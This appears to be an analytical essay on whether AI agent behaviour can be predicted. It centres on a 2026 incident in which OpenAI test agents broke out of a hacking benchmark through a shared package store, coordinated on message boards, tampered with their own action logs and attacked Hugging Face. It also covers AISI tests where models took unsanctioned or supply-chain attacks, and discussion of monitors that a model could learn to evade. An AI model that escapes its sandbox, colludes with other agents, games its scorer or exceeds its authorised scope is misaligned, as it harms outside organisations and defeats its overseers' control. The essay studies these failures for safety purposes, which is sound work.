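OpenAI gave the agents the light, generic instructions it uses for testing research models. After the incident, it measured how often a model breaks into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffold and instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. The company calls these experiments preliminary. If the result holds, much of the danger depended on the text and software around the model, which a developer can change without retraining it.

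The model and its environment are hard to separate here because an earlier environment helped shape the model. OpenAI trained the research prototype in May and June, when agents in training were already leaving one another notes in the package store. The company also trains its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and it believes that this habit carried over to channels it had not approved. Unlike Matthias's lifts, the prototype learned before the test, but in an environment whose faults OpenAI did not yet understand.

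Some results depended on the agents working as a group. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so an agent working alone can never find out how the scorer treats that answer. On the board, agents nearing the end of their allowance ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, and the others learned from the outcome. Wijk and colleagues believe that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the board's results alone, though they did not test this. Agents also delegated work in layers, and nine of 30 agents chosen at random had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator.

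On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours of the first success, though some may have joined only briefly. Agents often mentioned their peers when explaining why they joined. This resembles the conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured in simpler groups, but nobody has measured how strongly this model follows a majority.

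### The board that did not take off

About five hours before an agent started the board that led to the attack, other agents in the same set of tests had begun leaving messages in a different part of the store. The agent that started the later board did not know about them. The earlier board stayed small, but the later one drew in about 1,200 agents.

Something similar happened on the main board. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox and told the others about it, but no messages arrived. Five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created its own mailbox because the main list of messages had grown too long. This one came into use, and other agents then copied the arrangement.

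Several agents came up with the idea of a message board, which suggests that an event of this kind was likely. Small chances add up across many agents, as they do for a rare harmful step over a long run. If only one agent in 10,000 would start a board without prompting, there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents would. The real agents were not independent, since most were copies of one model with the same training and access to the same store, so it is less surprising that several had the same idea. But the calculation doesn't show which agent will start the board, when, or whether it will get a reply.

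The later course of the incident was even harder to predict because it depended on a chance discovery of exposed credentials, a mistaken belief about the scorer, and rules the agents made up as they went along. While their group was using hacked computers, one agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

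### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Cotra has since listed, in a personal capacity, five things she got wrong at the start of the investigation. She found about 1,200 agents working in large teams, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. The investigators also found several working communication channels, whereas she had suspected that press reports of agents leaving notes were garbled.

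The usual account in July was that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. An AI system assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. Most of the agents showed both motives, so the two reports differ mostly in emphasis.

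Cotra had not expected agents to give up their own chances for others, either. In one exchange, an agent that had agreed to a risky experiment tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that its task was already lost and the information would save hundreds, and the first agent appears to have gone ahead. Cotra was also surprised that agents tampered with records of their own actions. The investigators saw this succeed only in small tests and attribute it to the agents' wish to fool the automated scorer.

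Cotra evaluates AI systems for a living, so her surprise is good evidence that a careful outsider would have failed to predict much of this. But she began at the end of July, before OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had been using message boards since May. Her list of surprises also covers the attack's scale, organisation and motives, but not the fact that agents cheated on a test or got out of their environment.

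### Signs before July

OpenAI's report sets out a series of earlier events:

- On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that it could not complete without the internet. It tried to get out through the package store and failed.
- On 12 May, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day, and a message board grew from them.
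- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the store. Others, in a training or test run with limited internet access, used credentials they had found online to write to Hugging Face's platform. At about this time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and getting internet access it should not have had.
- On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator's control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
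- On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents put the store out of service. Responders found the takeover on 5 July and shut the store down.
- On 7 July, after repairs, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

Wijk and colleagues add that several OpenAI researchers described a general tendency, dating back to at least May, for these models to build unauthorised message boards. Other companies' agents had built similar boards in other incidents.

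OpenAI did not know all of this in July. It learned how cheating had grown during training when it reread old records after the attack. The same review showed that the more serious kinds of unapproved communication had risen sharply, although unapproved communication overall had not become more frequent. But someone at the company saw the agent's behaviour in late May, someone handled the alert of 27 June, and several people dealt with the takeover in early July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

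### Could anyone have foreseen it?

OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that led the models away from their goal. The agents also escaped through flaws in the store that neither OpenAI nor the store's maker knew about. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents launching an attack without authorisation. On this view, the company had taken sensible precautions by closing off the agents' environments, monitoring its network and repairing the store after the June takeover, and nobody could have guarded against something that had never happened.

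The argument that the incident resulted from an unlikely combination of factors is weaker because the factors were not independent. Impossible tasks make a persistent agent search longer, which makes it more likely to find the message board. The same combination had also occurred less than two weeks before the restart, when agents on the same benchmark, at least one of them running on the same research model, used a message board and took over the store. Because this had already happened once under nearly the same conditions, the later incident is unlikely to have been a freak accident.

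The unknown flaws are a better argument, because nobody can repair a flaw that nobody has found. But the test measured how well the models could find such flaws, and they had just found one in the store itself. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the routes that agents had used in June. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. The repairs did not address the general problem, which was that agents would search the store for weaknesses and share what they found.

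OpenAI could have guarded against that kind of event without knowing about the flaw. It could have given each run its own store, or kept the tests closed until somebody had read what the agents were writing to one another. Much of the evidence was in plain language, so opacity was not the main obstacle. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since extended to such tests would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the company improved its detection methods after it knew what to look for.

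Hindsight also makes the earlier signs look clearer than they were. Strange network traffic is normal in a test of hacking ability, and the responders on 27 June may reasonably have seen it as an unruly experiment. The June takeover harmed only OpenAI, and damage to a company's own equipment is not obviously the same kind of harm as an attack on another company. The late-May episode was closer to the July attack, since agents used other people's credentials on Hugging Face's platform. But it happened in unrelated work, OpenAI has found no link between the two, and it did not involve breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

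How foreseeable the incident was therefore depends on the date. In April, hardly anyone would have listed a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents among the risks of a benchmark. By 6 July, OpenAI had evidence that agents in this test would break out of their limits, cooperate and take control of whatever they reached, and the internet was an obvious next step. That was specific enough to suggest precautions, even without knowing that Hugging Face would be the target or how many agents would be involved. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

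Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs less than six hours after the alert of 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day, which shows that a fast response was possible. Stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI could still have restarted the tests with the same shared store. The most important decision was to restart the tests on 7 July, two days after responders had found that agents controlled the store.

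## What complete knowledge of the model would predict

The OpenAI agents left much of the evidence in plain language, but most of an agent's dispositions never appear on a message board. Interpretability research looks for them inside the model. We can see how much of the responsibility gap this research could close by supposing that it succeeds completely.

### How far interpretability had come

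By late 2026, knowledge of what happens inside models was far from complete. One obstacle is that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers work around this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first one's activity as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Anthropic applied the method to one of its large models in 2024. *Does Safe AI mean nothing bad can ever happen?*, a post by a discussion group on an AI safety course, describes the resulting list of features as enormous, incomplete and computationally intensive to produce. When researchers held one feature at a fixed strength, the model's behaviour changed reliably, but with side effects that were hard to limit.

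The group also lists successes, including work by Marks and colleagues (2025), who used interpretability methods to uncover a model's hidden objective that testers had missed when they only questioned the model. Other researchers have built probes, which are simple detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs that it is making something up. The group considers probes useful as early warnings but not as guarantees. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI.

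The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites newer work on how a model's representations of language form during training, and on activation oracles, which are models that answer questions in plain language about another model's internal activity. But when Anthropic explained its models' break-ins in September 2026, it still relied mainly on reading what the models had done and written.

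In one sense, complete knowledge of a model is already available. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on a text x and get p(y | x), the probability of each continuation y. But this tells them nothing general about texts they haven't tried. Complete interpretability would have to provide general facts, for example that a model believes any sender who mentions an earlier telephone call. The discussion group calls complete understanding a very strong assumption, because nobody has a candidate theory that would provide it. The rest of the argument assumes it anyway.

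### Two explanations of one record

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict what an AI system will do in new conditions from its past behaviour alone. They assume that the system acts as if it had a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and that it chooses the option that is best according to this model. They also assume that it has learned exactly what each choice leads to in familiar conditions.

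In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. Types 1 and 4 have high blood pressure and the others have low. Treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 per cent, so the AI prescribes treatment 1.

Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at the high value. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models, A and B, that make the same predictions about everything observed so far but different ones about these new patients. Their equations give the following results.

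| Patient type | Usual pressure | Treatments that work at usual pressure | At high pressure, according to A | At high pressure, according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | low | 1 only | neither | 0 only |
| 3 | low | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | high | both | both | both |
| 5 | low | neither | 1 only | 0 only |

If the AI's world model is A, it predicts that treatment 0 will succeed with probability 0.2 and treatment 1 with probability 0.8, so it prescribes treatment 1. If its world model is B, it predicts probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, so it prescribes treatment 0. A and B fit the past data equally well because they differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has treated at high pressure.

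The observed record still narrows the possibilities. Types 1 and 4 make up 40 per cent of patients and do well on treatment 1 at high pressure, so the AI must expect treatment 1 to succeed at least 40 per cent of the time, and could expect up to 100 per cent. For treatment 0 the range is 20 to 80 per cent. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

The observer could do so if high pressure were common enough in the record. Let s be the share of patients with high pressure, and let P₁ and P₀ be the shares of all patients who had high pressure and did well on treatment 1 and treatment 0. In this example, the AI is certain to prefer treatment 1 only if

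P₁ − P₀ > 1 − s.

The left side is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the condition fails. If 90 per cent of past patients had had high pressure, a lead of just over 0.1 would have been enough. Observing the AI in several kinds of hospital can also tighten the limits.

An engineer who could read in the AI's internals what it expects for type 5 at high pressure would know whether it held A or B, and therefore which treatment it would choose, before anyone took the second drug. The engineer could not learn this from any amount of data from familiar conditions.

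Behaviour leaves other questions open too. Bellot and colleagues call a system fair if, according to its own world model, a person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Observers can never tell from the system's behaviour that it is unfair in this sense, or that it is close to fair. The system may also have learned a goal that only correlated with the intended one during training. If observers know nothing about how closely the two goals match, they can infer nothing about its choices in new conditions. Marks and colleagues managed to find a hidden objective of this kind, so some of the benefit of knowing more about the model is already available.

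### A change that nobody has described

The second drug was an easy case because everyone knew exactly what it did. Bellot and colleagues also consider an unspecified change, where the AI learns that something about blood pressure will be different at a new hospital, but not what. They prove that an observer who has only the AI's past behaviour then cannot rule out any choice, however much data she has. The gap between the expected success of treatment 1 and treatment 0 could be anything from −1 to 1.

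Some of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the AI's internals. The observer doesn't know what the AI expects for patients nobody has seen, or how it will fill in the missing description of the change. With complete interpretability, an engineer could answer both questions and work out the AI's choice from only the exact notice it receives.

But the AI's weights don't contain the change at the new hospital or the information the AI will receive about it. Suppose the engineer knows that the world model is A, and let q be the fraction of new patients of each type who have high pressure. Treatment 1 then succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.4q and treatment 0 with probability 0.6 − 0.4q, which are equal at q = 0.25. The engineer can therefore predict that an AI that knows q will prescribe treatment 1 if more than a quarter of patients have high pressure and treatment 0 if fewer do, but she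 can't determine q from the weights.

If the change can also affect some types more than others, and treatment does not alter blood pressure, the gap under A is between −0.4 and 0.8. Knowing the model's internals narrows this range considerably, but the sign of the gap, and therefore the choice, still depends on the hospital.

When the AI's internals are known, a little information about the hospital can be enough to predict what the AI will do. In another version of the example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90 per cent of patients have high pressure, up from 40. Bellot and colleagues find that this figure and the AI's past behaviour may not be enough to predict which treatment it will prescribe, but that knowing the internals as well is enough. For patients with high pressure, an AI with world model A prescribes treatment 1 and an AI with world model B prescribes treatment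 0, however the change affects the different types.

The example illustrates a logical point and doesn't measure any real agent. Bellot and colleagues assume a consistent decision-maker and unlimited data, and warn that their results may be unreliable for systems with feedback. An agent that keeps reading the results of its own actions is such a system. Feedback gives the environment more ways to affect the agent, so it is unlikely to make the unknown change less important.

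### Programs that no general test can judge

Complete knowledge of an agent's model would allow many conditional predictions of the form "if this text arrives, the agent will probably do that". But the text that arrives would still depend on the choices of customers, thieves and other agents.

There are also arguments that behaviour would be unpredictable even if the inputs were known. One uses Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property, such as "sometimes pays a stranger", and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

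To prove this, suppose a procedure could tell, for any program, whether it ever pays a stranger. For any program P, write a program Q that runs P in a sealed space where it cannot pay anyone and then, if P finishes, pays a stranger. Q pays a stranger exactly when P finishes, so the procedure could also tell whether any given program finishes or runs forever.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that used the procedure to check whether it would itself finish and then did the opposite, running for ever if the answer was yes and stopping if the answer was no. An agent that can write and run code can run any program, so no general procedure can predict whether such an agent will finish.

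This argument rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. The payment program with five rules is easy to analyse. Q is also easy to analyse if its payments have to go through a bank that refuses payments to strangers, because then it pays no stranger whether or not P finishes.

The theorem also depends on programs that can run for ever. If a deployer stops the agent after 1,000 steps and limits the running time of each tool, the question is only whether P finishes within the limit, which anyone can answer by running P until then. The number of possible inputs is also finite if their length is limited. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 different texts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody can try them all, but a good theory of the model might overcome this problem of size, whereas no theory could overcome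 a proof of impossibility.

The theorem also does not apply to a procedure that may answer "don't know". Many programming languages have an automatic check like this, which rejects some harmless programs so that it never accepts one with a certain kind of fault. A deployer could likewise run only the agents that pass such a check.

*Does Safe AI mean nothing bad can ever happen?* includes Rice's theorem "only for completeness" and rightly doesn't rely on it, arguing that a worst-case result reveals little about what engineers can build.

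### Rules without a shortcut

Another obstacle is computational irreducibility, named by the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who discusses it in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). A process is irreducible if nobody can learn its outcome faster than by working through its steps. The halving and tripling puzzle from the first section may be an example.

Wolfram's best-known case is Rule 30, which acts on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from one black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues without any obvious pattern.

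A person who understands Rule 30 completely apparently still has to compute about a thousand rows to learn the colour of the middle cell in the thousandth row. Anyone can learn the rule in a minute, and the starting row is known exactly, so the difficulty does not come from hidden information or, as in chaos, from small measurement errors that grow.

"Apparently" is necessary because irreducibility is hard to prove. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a faster method exists for that middle cell, so irreducibility was then a conjecture even for his favourite example, and nobody can simply assume it for an AI agent.

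Some questions about an irreducible process can be answered without running it. A black region can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction, so after 1,000 steps every cell more than 1,000 places from the start must still be white. Similarly, rules can exclude a kind of harm even when a particular event, like the colour of one cell, may be impossible to predict without running the process.

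The lack of a shortcut for predicting an agent's behavior also matters little when the run is short. A developer who had every reply from the environment could quickly simulate a run of 200 steps, so the unknown inputs are a much larger obstacle to prediction.

### Proving that a model never does something

An optimist about interpretability can answer that nobody needs to know the inputs in advance. Engineers who understood a model completely might prove that it never does a certain thing, whatever text it receives. That proof would cover the thief's lie, the customer's odd request and every reply from another agent.

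The reply needs a small correction for models that choose words at random. A language model gives every possible next token i a score sᵢ and then turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

Every token has a nonzero probability because e^s is always positive, so every harmful sentence does too. Unless the scaffold discards unlikely tokens, the best possible guarantee is that the chance of a harmful step is at most some tiny number ε, whatever the input.

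A limit ε on the chance of a harmful step, whatever the agent reads, would still be very useful, because the chance of at least one harmful step in n steps is then at most n × ε. If ε is one in a billion, an agent that takes ten million steps has at most a 1 per cent chance of taking any harmful step. This holds even if an attacker chooses each message after reading the agent's previous answer. Results from prompt-injection contests can't support such a claim, because they cover only the attacks that people thought of.

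*Does Safe AI mean nothing bad can ever happen?* lists a theory strong enough to support verifiable claims about a model's behaviour among the things researchers still have to build. If they built it, system-level unpredictability would be much less of a problem for any X the proof covered. So it matters a great deal which X a proof about a model can cover.

### The same words in different situations

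*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a reason to expect that X will often be out of reach. Whether an act does harm usually depends on its context, and the model sees only part of that context. In the essay's examples, a phishing email reads like any other email, and a student who asks for an essay on the causes of a war may be cheating on homework, which the request doesn't reveal. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask questions that any biologist might ask. Someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading frame himself. The essay cites research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones.

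Suppose an agent receives exactly the same text x in two situations. In the first, a real supplier has changed its bank account. In the second, a thief has written the message. The model updates the payment details with some probability r, which must be the same in both situations because the model receives nothing but x. It wrongly refuses the supplier with probability 1 − r and wrongly accepts the thief's request with probability r, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever r is.

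If a thief and a real supplier send the agent the same message x, training can make it less likely to pay the thief only by making it less likely to obey the supplier. Complete knowledge of the weights would not remove this tradeoff, because a proof that the agent never pays a thief who writes x would also prove that it never obeys a supplier who writes x. The agent can do better only by obtaining another fact, for example by phoning the supplier, and a rule requiring that call is a precaution in the scaffold.

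Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to apply safety measures to the model and sometimes to the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because the essay he criticises already admits exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and so, in a different way, is the reproduction of copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

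The cases differ in how much a developer loses by refusing everything that looks the same. A footnote to the essay gives an example. A model can't tell whether the person in an intimate picture has consented, so it can avoid making pictures without consent only by refusing to make any intimate pictures. Many developers accept that loss, but hardly any would accept a model that refuses to write emails. So a proof over all inputs is worth having where the forbidden act is recognisable in the text itself, or where developers can do without the harmless versions.

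A spending limit or a design like CaMeL can already rule out an action for every input without anybody understanding the model. A proof about the model would add most for harms that a reader can recognise in the text but a simple program can't, such as an abusive article about a named volunteer or an offer of work below the minimum wage. O'Keefe is right to attribute these gains to the model, but they don't extend to the payment to the thief.

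Harm can also come from combining parts that each have a guarantee. The course group compares this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker makes an existing program do something hostile by controlling the order in which it runs its own legitimate instructions, without adding harmful code. Similarly, an unsafe agent could use a safe agent's tools in a sequence that the safe agent's designers never considered, while the safe agent behaves as they intended.

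The analogy shows that guarantees for the parts don't automatically add up to a guarantee for the whole, though sometimes they do. For example, if money can leave a company only through one service, a guarantee about that service holds for any sequence of actions an agent invents. The group asks whether safe AI would ensure that nothing bad ever happens, a standard that almost nothing people build would meet.

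### Reading a model while it runs

Engineers could also read the model's internal state as inputs arrive instead of trying to predict the inputs, since a message is known once the model has read it. With complete interpretability, a monitor could determine what the model was about to do and why, even if the monitor had never processed a similar message.

The warning would often come late. The model can form an intention to pay the thief, if "intention" is the right word, only after it reads his message, and it may call the payment tool within seconds. Better knowledge of the model can't lengthen that interval, because it can't begin until the message arrives.

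A few seconds' warning is enough for software that can block a payment, but not for an employee who has to read the message and telephone somebody. The technician with the Mars vehicle had the same difficulty, since his pictures of the sandstorm were already minutes old when he saw them. A warning gives a person control only if it leaves her enough time to react. Deployers can provide more time without changing the model by delaying actions that are hard to undo. If the company holds the first payment to a new account for three days, a warning that comes two seconds before the request is early enough.

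Some harms take many steps, so even a late warning leaves time to intervene. The attack on Hugging Face lasted days, and the preparations for it lasted longer. But warnings only help if people act on them, and in June OpenAI's staff advised that there was no need to stop a run that had set off an alarm.

False alarms make this harder. Suppose that one step in 100,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of harmful steps and wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000. Over 100,000 steps, it would raise about 100 false alarms and, almost always, one true alarm. It is practical for software to delay those 101 steps for a further check, but a person reviewing them may well dismiss the true alarm after dismissing so many false ones.

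The course group raises another difficulty. A capable model might learn to do the same harmful computation in a form that the monitor doesn't detect, especially if its training rewards it for avoiding alarms. Complete interpretability would by definition reveal the new form too. But the developer would need complete knowledge of the model again after each round of training, and one who was still analysing last month's model would be in the same position as OpenAI when it reread its training records after the attack.

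### Explaining a run afterwards

Zhu and colleagues argue that understanding a model is also different from understanding a long run of an agent. They accept that current methods work for single components, such as the part that interprets images, but an agent passes results from one component to another over many steps. In their example, an agent misreads something at step t. This limits its reasoning at step t + 2 and affects its choice of tool at t + 4, but the task fails only at t + 7. Even an accurate explanation of step t + 7 may leave out the cause.

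The explanations are also hard to combine. One method highlights parts of a picture, another highlights words, and a log lists actions. There is no common scale for judging whether the failure came more from the picture or from the choice of tool. If the agent serves many users at once, the investigator must first work out which explanations belong to the request that failed.

Zhu and colleagues use SHAP, a popular method for explaining predictions, as an example. It measures how much each input contributes by comparing results with and without it, across every combination of inputs. That works for a loan decision based on income, age and debts, since one can still estimate the decision when any of them is missing. It breaks down for the parts of an agent, because an agent missing its perception, planner or tools fails. If three parts are all necessary, the method gives each exactly one third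 of the credit, whichever part made the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues' argument is conceptual and reports no experiments, and part of it concerns current tools. With complete knowledge of the model and a full record of the run, an investigator would know every text the model received and could explain each response. To test whether a misreading at step t caused the failure, she could correct it and run the agent again from there, as Anthropic's engineers did in their replays. The environment might reply differently after the correction, so she would need a copy of the environment or a good guess at its replies. She would also need a record of the agent's memory, including which notes it wrote, retrieved or ignored. Zhu and colleagues observe that current interpretability tools don't expose this.

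Asking an agent for its reasons cannot replace knowledge of the model. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can be persuasive without matching how it reached its answer, and Bellot and colleagues doubt that observers can trust what a system says it would do.

Complete interpretability would therefore help far more after a harm than before it. Afterwards, the thief's message is in the log, and an engineer who understands the model can explain exactly how it led to the payment. Before the message arrived, the same engineer could have said only that a message of that kind would work, though that would have been enough for a company deciding whether to require a telephone call.

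## Predicting behaviour by testing the whole system

A company can learn how often its agent pays the wrong person without being able to explain any single payment. Insurers predict fires in the same way. If an insurer covers 100,000 similar houses and fire destroys one in 500 each year, it expects about 200 fires. If the fires are independent, the number will fall between 172 and 228 in about 19 years out of 20. The insurer doesn't know which houses will burn or why, but it can set a price because the total varies little from year to year.

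Testing a whole agent gives the same kind of knowledge. Testers run the model with its scaffold and tools in some environment many times and count the failures, without needing a theory of how the model works.

Often they count none, and it is easy to read too much into a clean record. Suppose that the agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, independently each time. The chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that 3,000 clean runs leave plausible, a statistician solves

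(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large n the answer is always about 3/n, and statisticians call this the rule of three. The same calculation gave the ceiling of 2.3 per cent on attacks against Anthropic's browser agents after 129 scenarios without a success.

At a million runs a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The 95 per cent confidence means only that an agent with a rate of 0.1 per cent or more would produce such a clean record at most one time in 20.

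To lower the ceiling to one failure a day at that volume, testers would need three million runs without a failure. That may be affordable for short answers, but not for long tasks. The median run of one OpenAI model in a hacking test from December 2026 cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, three million runs would cost about half a billion dollars.

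### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three counts all clean runs equally, although some come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that difference. A model that chooses its words at random may refuse a dangerous question 999 times and answer it once. The paper defines a question's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A tester who asks 1,000 questions once each may see no failures, but measuring each question's elicitation probability shows which ones are most likely to cause a failure, and most of the risk comes from those.

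In an invented example, the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test questions is 10^−3 (one in 1,000) and the tenth highest is 10^−6 (one in a million). These mark the top 0.1 per cent and the top 1 per cent of questions, so the exponent halves when the group becomes ten times smaller. If the pattern continues, the worst question in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−1.5, or about 3 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 10^−0.75, or about 18 per cent. The operator of a service that receives 100,000 such questions should therefore expect one that elicits a dangerous answer about 18 per cent of the time, even though the test probably produced none.

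Jones and colleagues give each question a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with its elicitation probability p. If S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the test's ten highest scores and extend it to shares too small to appear in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line, but it doesn't guarantee that ten scores are enough to find the right line.

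To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared forecasts from a small sample with the results from a larger one. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. For forecasts of the worst question across all the sample sizes tried, the figure was 72 per cent and the average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must have been far off. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

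In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions in which one option was bad, for example because it would give the model more power or keep it from being shut down. Its standing instructions varied across 100,000 jobs and personalities. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. Developers need forecasts for questions where no instructions in the test sample made the model favour that option, and for those the average error was 0.14.

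The method is better than a bare count of failures, but the experiments differ greatly from the conditions a working agent faces. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and the test questions came from the same source as the later ones. They also warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended situations. For a single answer, a tester can often read the probability of particular words directly from the model. An agent's failure also depends on the environment's responses, so a tester would have to repeat whole runs from the same starting point, which would take much more computation.

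### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often whole agents take unsanctioned actions. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the number of runs behind the 19 unsanctioned actions in its July 2026 hacking exercise. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 14.4 per cent for the underlying rate.

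AISI had left the internet on so that agents could download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the set-up differed from anything the public can use. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks that agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the information they needed.

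None of the seven models went out of bounds at the average rate of 8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its out-of-bounds actions in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took all the others, in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often, the average would have been higher with no change in any model's behaviour.

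The interval also assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so ten affected runs are weaker evidence than ten separate events would be. The true uncertainty is wider than the interval, and estimating how much wider would require working out which runs influenced which.

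### One model with four rates

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would behave similarly. This time other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The filters against hacking were again off. AISI counted completed supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker gets harmful code into software that other people rely on.

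GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* adds that GPT-5.5 was given a smaller set of tests, so its result of zero is weaker evidence than it seems.

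Small details of the set-up made a large difference to Astra's behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. When AISI rewrote the instructions so that anything not listed was explicitly out of scope, Astra completed attacks much less often, but still did occasionally.

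OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order, and the company describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious warnings as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

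Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes results that AISI reported in July 2026 from its hacking tests. Every model tested, including Sol, tried to cheat at least some of the time, meaning that it took an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach its goal.

| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet, July 2026 | Unsanctioned action against real targets | 1 of 35 runs (3%) | no figure |
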